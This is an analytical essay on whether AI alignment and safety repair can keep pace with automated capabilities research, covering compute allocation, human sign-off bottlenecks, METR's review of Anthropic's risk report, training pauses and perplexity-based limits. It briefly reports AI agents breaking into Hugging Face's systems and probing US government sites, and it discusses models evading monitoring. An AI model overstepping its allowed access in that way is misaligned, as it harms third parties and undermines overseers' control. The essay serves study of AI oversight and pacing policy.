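| 1% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 33% | 6.6 | 2.6 |

The table compares each output with that of a 5% share of the same total compute. Diminishing returns make a cut in compute less damaging, but they also make it harder to catch up. A company that quadruples its safety share from 5% to 20% only doubles its safety output.

If safety research gets a constant share of compute, the ratio of alignment progress to capability progress stays steady only if returns diminish equally fast for both. Suppose progress scales with compute to the power 0.5 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety, perhaps because more experiments can't settle safety's conceptual questions. If total compute quadruples every year for three years, it grows 64-fold, and alignment progress per unit of capability progress falls by about a third. If the exponents are swapped, as one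 might expect in a neglected field with plenty of easy results left, the ratio improves by about half.

Gan's model is less favourable to the commenter than any of these cases. In it, capabilities research speeds up as total compute grows, but safety learning depends only on safety's *share* of compute. Safety research with a constant 5% then falls behind capabilities research as the company expands. Gan assumes this dependence on share and has not measured it, and it seems too pessimistic if agents can turn extra compute into useful alignment work. But the model does show how much the commenter's reply depends on safety research using extra compute productively.

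### A lead measured in tokens

Another forum post, from around 2023, calculates what developers could achieve if they switched completely from capabilities research to alignment research. In its scenario, a cautious group is some months ahead of its rivals. The group keeps up its pace until further progress would be too dangerous, then stops capabilities research and uses its compute to run copies of its best model as alignment researchers.

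Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The post supposes that the developers trained their model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second. The post assumes that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work. To turn this into a workforce:

1. One copy of the model writes about 50 tokens a second.
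2. The post supposes that ten copies share the 100 tokens, writing ten each. Each group of ten copies then does five seconds of a researcher's work every second.
3. The group works 24 hours a day and a person works eight, so in a month it does 15 months of work.

The post concludes that each month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, or nearly 19,000 years of research. This seems too low on its own assumptions. At 500 tokens a second per group, 23 million tokens a second is enough for 46,000 groups. The difference is the factor of three for the working day, which the post apparently counts in the researchers' speed but leaves out of the total.

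That correction matters much less than the assumption that a second's worth of research takes 100 tokens, a number the author admits to having more or less made up. If it takes 1,000, the workforce is ten times smaller. It also matters whether copies can split those tokens between them. If one copy has to write all 100 in sequence, it does only a month and a half of work each month, however many copies work beside it. The 25-year chain of dependent steps in the earlier example would then take almost 17 years instead of 20 months.

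The calculation also assumes that all the compute goes to thinking and none to experiments. If the researchers need half the chips for testing, only half as many researchers can run. Other problems listed in the post include a shortage of people to supervise the work and the risk that thieves copy the model and erase the lead at once. Its author finds the situation frightening and would much prefer developers to slow down together.

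Still, a pause might achieve more than a constant share of compute. If progress is proportional to compute, one month with all the compute on alignment equals 20 months at 5%. With square-root returns, it equals about four and a half months, which is still valuable to a company with only a short lead.

### Proposals to change the split

Several people have proposed fixing a larger share in advance. Gan cites a 2024 call by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to commit now to spending 25% of their compute on safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based partly on nuclear plants, where ptd says safety accounts for 20 to 30% of capital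 costs. ptd concedes that 25% is far too little for models that strong, but thinks companies might agree to it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capabilities research directly and having companies log what all their chips are doing and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a limit. With one, it takes 20% and customers get 51%. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Outsiders might therefore be able to check a commitment of this kind, though they would have found it hard to check OpenAI's promise.

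Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want rules that remain effective when companies relabel their work, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up capabilities. This is sensible for a limit on capabilities, but it could discourage research that serves both safety and capabilities.

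Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research, which would also slow the arrival of more dangerous models. The better source depends on how much customers lose by waiting longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research would otherwise release. Gan finds that capabilities research is the better source when it takes more than about 64% of compute, and cites one leading lab's accounts, in which at least 73% is used for something other than serving paying customers. On those numbers, safety should draw on capabilities research too. In Gan's main scenario, spending more on safety early cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, even when all the extra compute comes from customers. These risk figures are assumptions rather than forecasts.

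A company could also give each new model to its safety teams before its capabilities researchers get it. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limits on which models companies may use for research. Dean and Larsen compare their scheme with delays before a company uses a new model for its own research. Either measure could give alignment work a head start without reassigning any chips.

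The gain from giving the safety team a new model first depends on how much better the model is and how long capabilities researchers wait for it. Suppose a company has a new model every six months, and research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would unaided, and three times as fast with the new one. If the safety team has the new model throughout, it does 18 months' worth of unaided work in the six months. If capabilities researchers wait one month, they do 17 months' worth, so the safety team does about 6% more. With a three-month wait, it does 20% more.

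A head start of a few weeks therefore helps only modestly unless the new model is a big improvement. It also means the safety team relies on the model before anyone has had much time to test it. That is acceptable for writing code that people can run and check, but it is a poor basis for asking the model whether its successor is safe.

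## Whether human approval sets the pace

Faster models do little to shorten sign-off, the last stage of a repair, because people read, argue and change their minds at much the same speed whatever their agents can do. If agents speed up all the other stages, sign-off will take a growing share of the time, and it may slow repair more than it slows capabilities research.

### One slow stage

Suppose that stage $i$ of a job takes a share $f_i$ of the total time without AI, and that AI makes that stage $s_i$ times faster. The speedup of the whole job is then

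$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

In the earlier example of a ten-week repair, sign-off takes two weeks. If agents do everything else 20 times faster, the other eight weeks shrink to 0.4 and the repair takes 2.4 weeks, a speedup of about 4.2. The same agents speed up a capabilities loop by a factor of about 10.3 if people account for only 5% of its time. The ratio $r/c$ is then about 0.4, slightly below the minimum of 0.5 needed by the imaginary company that spends half of each year repairing its latest model. Its repairs take about six weeks, but a new generation arrives every five.

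The result depends heavily on how fast the agents are:

| Agents' speedup of the automated stages | Speedup of repair (20% human) | Speedup of capabilities (5% human) | Ratio $r/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

While agents are only modestly useful, they speed up alignment repair and capability research almost equally, and a staff survey would probably miss the difference. The difference grows as the agents improve, so evidence of equal speedups today would not be a good reason to expect them later.

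Human review could also determine whether repair finishes before the danger point. If repair needs 8 years and the danger point is 10 years away, speeding up both repair and capability gains tenfold means repair finishes 2.4 months before the danger point. But if human review takes up 0.3 years of the repair and cannot go any faster, repair takes $0.3 + 7.7/10 = 1.07$ years and finishes just under a month after the danger point, which arrives at 1.0 years.

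People could decide faster to avoid holding up research, but they would probably decide worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to ordinary progress if everyone were awake for only 100 minutes a day. At that rate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led them to a much riskier course.

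### What sign-off consists of

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, which reports how the model did in safety tests. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. These documents are based on automated tests, the opinions of expert testers, surveys of staff who have used the model and sometimes a review by outsiders.

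METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines in unusual detail how Anthropic argued, in February 2026, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer measure it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

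METR, which evaluates AI models, criticized the survey on several points. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. The heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it noted that people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

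METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible account of the model automating a dangerous field, rather than on the report. So some of the best evidence that the model was safe to release arrived after its release. That is tolerable if the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody could rely on such late evidence for a model that might be dangerous.

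METR's outside review ran from 6 March to 27 April, a little over seven weeks, and the public could use the model throughout. It does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed when METR finished. Such a review could probably be done faster, since METR was still trying out the process and spent part of the time exchanging drafts with Anthropic.

Even so, seven weeks would be a long time in an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay at their past levels and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, capabilities would advance as much during a seven-week review as they now do in 17 months.

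The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the answer right for Opus 5. His complaint and METR's are both about quality, and neither describes a company held up by its reviewers. The formula treats sign-off as a fixed block of time, but a company can shorten it by accepting weaker evidence or by letting outside reviewers finish later. That makes the repair look faster, but the decision is wrong more often.

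### When AI fills the queue

Sign-off could even become slower than it was without AI, because agents produce more for people to check. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

In the formula, an overloaded stage has an $s_i$ below one. If agents produce so much evidence that sign-off takes four weeks instead of two, the ten-week repair takes 4.4 weeks and its speedup falls from 4.2 to 2.3. A company could avoid this by telling its agents to run fewer studies and explain them better. But it would have to notice the problem and accept less output while its managers are measuring output.

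### Whether people can get out of the way

Human approval doesn't have to set the pace of automated research. Carlsmith distinguishes automated alignment research from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good. Before that point, agents could keep working while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. He adds that this avoids a bottleneck only if things are going well.

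Some of the gain comes from having people review while the agents work, though this overlap saves the least time when agents are fastest. If agents only double the speed of the other stages, the ten-week repair takes four weeks of agent work and two of sign-off. If people can do all their reviewing during those four weeks, the total falls from six weeks to four. If agents make those stages 20 times faster, the same overlap saves only 0.4 weeks, because the agent work takes 0.4 weeks and the review still takes two.

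The agents could also start the next piece of work without waiting, which removes the delay, but they may then build on a mistake before anyone finds it. If reviewers need two weeks to notice a fault, agents working at 20 times human speed will have done 40 weeks' worth of further work, some of which depends on the faulty result. For experiments inside a secure system, the company can throw the work away and lose only some computing power. Carlsmith's arrangement suits that kind of research well, but not the decision to release a model or put it in charge of training its successor, which may be much harder to undo than to make.

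AI could also shorten the review itself by condensing the evidence. If a good summary let people do two weeks of sign-off in two working days, the repair would take 0.8 weeks, a speedup of 12.5, compared with 10.3 for the capabilities loop. This is perhaps the best hope for keeping people involved without repair falling behind. But the reviewers would have to trust the summary, and agents' mistakes in judging safety evidence are among the hardest for people to catch. Even short statements written by people can easily leave out something important, as in Anthropic's survey. The statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold left out that one of them had never directly answered the question, which METR learned only from its correspondence with the company.

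#### Capabilities research waits too

In the example, people take up 20% of the time in repair and only 5% in capabilities research, but both numbers are invented. If people took up 20% of both loops, the two speedups would be equal however fast the agents were. Google DeepMind's figures on code changes show that capabilities research still needs people, and it also needs time that extra labour can't remove. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

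One such training run would change whether repair or the danger point comes first. If 0.25 of the 10 years to the danger point is training time that cannot be shortened, a tenfold speedup of everything else means the danger point arrives after about 1.22 years. Repair, with its 0.3 years of human review, finishes about eight weeks earlier. It would finish after the danger point only if its fixed delay were more than about 2.7 months longer than the training delay. But companies may be able to avoid some of the training time by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, and a repair may need a long training run of its own.

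The human share of capabilities research also seems to be shrinking quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. The human share of safety decisions could shrink too, but only if people agreed to let AI make them. A company can decide which programming change to keep by looking at a score, and a wrong choice loses it some money. That difference from safety decisions is a good reason to expect, and to want, human review to last longer in alignment repair than in capabilities research.

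Human approval need not favour capabilities if capabilities research has to wait for it. Suppose the imaginary company doesn't use a new model for research until its people have approved the repairs to the last one. A new generation then arrives about every six weeks instead of every five, and every model gets repaired. That delay is small, but waiting slows the company more as agents improve. With unlimited agents, the company could produce a new generation every 0.6 months but would need 1.2 months for each repair, so waiting would halve its pace.

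To set the pace of automated research, human approval would have to cover use inside the company. Companies use their newest systems internally first, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, so a review just before public release wouldn't stop them from using those systems to develop more capable ones.

### Whether developers would wait

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause came in July, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the second, which OpenAI announced in September. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

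OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, as Condon's report implies, the pause lasted closer to six days. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

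This shows that a leading company will stop, at least briefly, when something has visibly gone wrong. The remedy was also relatively easy to check, since engineers can test whether a computer can reach the internet. A company would find it harder to pause for months over unclear evidence about a model's intentions, with no visible incident and rivals still training.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He has access to the internal evidence and a commercial interest in moving fast, yet his statement comes close to saying that repair is already falling behind. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails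 in new essay*). In it, Amodei writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Nobody in the United States currently requires human approval, and President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". A company that waits for approval therefore risks losing its lead to one that doesn't.

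### Limits that require proof

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed getting round this by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer has to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

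A rule like this would make the capabilities loop wait for sign-off at every company that followed it. Slow repair would still delay better models, but it would no longer let a dangerous model arrive before the repairs were done. The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it and what would happen to one that didn't. It also makes the reviewers' job harder, because they would have to judge whether a proof of safeguards was good enough while the whole company waited.

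To tell when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests perplexity. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the case for it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. If a model reads a text of $n$ tokens and gives probability $p_j$ to the token that actually comes next at step $j$, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_j, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

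A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The measure applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, sets them out:

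- Loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
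- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup is roughly $c$, which companies can't yet measure well. But a limit that left it out wouldn't account for what makes slow human review dangerous.

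*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity alone could slow progress. Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. In the example with agents 20 times faster, halving the capabilities speedup would raise $r/c$ from 0.4 to about 0.8, enough for the imaginary company to finish its repairs on time. At the top of Ivanov's range, the ratio would be about 0.54, which is barely enough. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into the methods it didn't cover.
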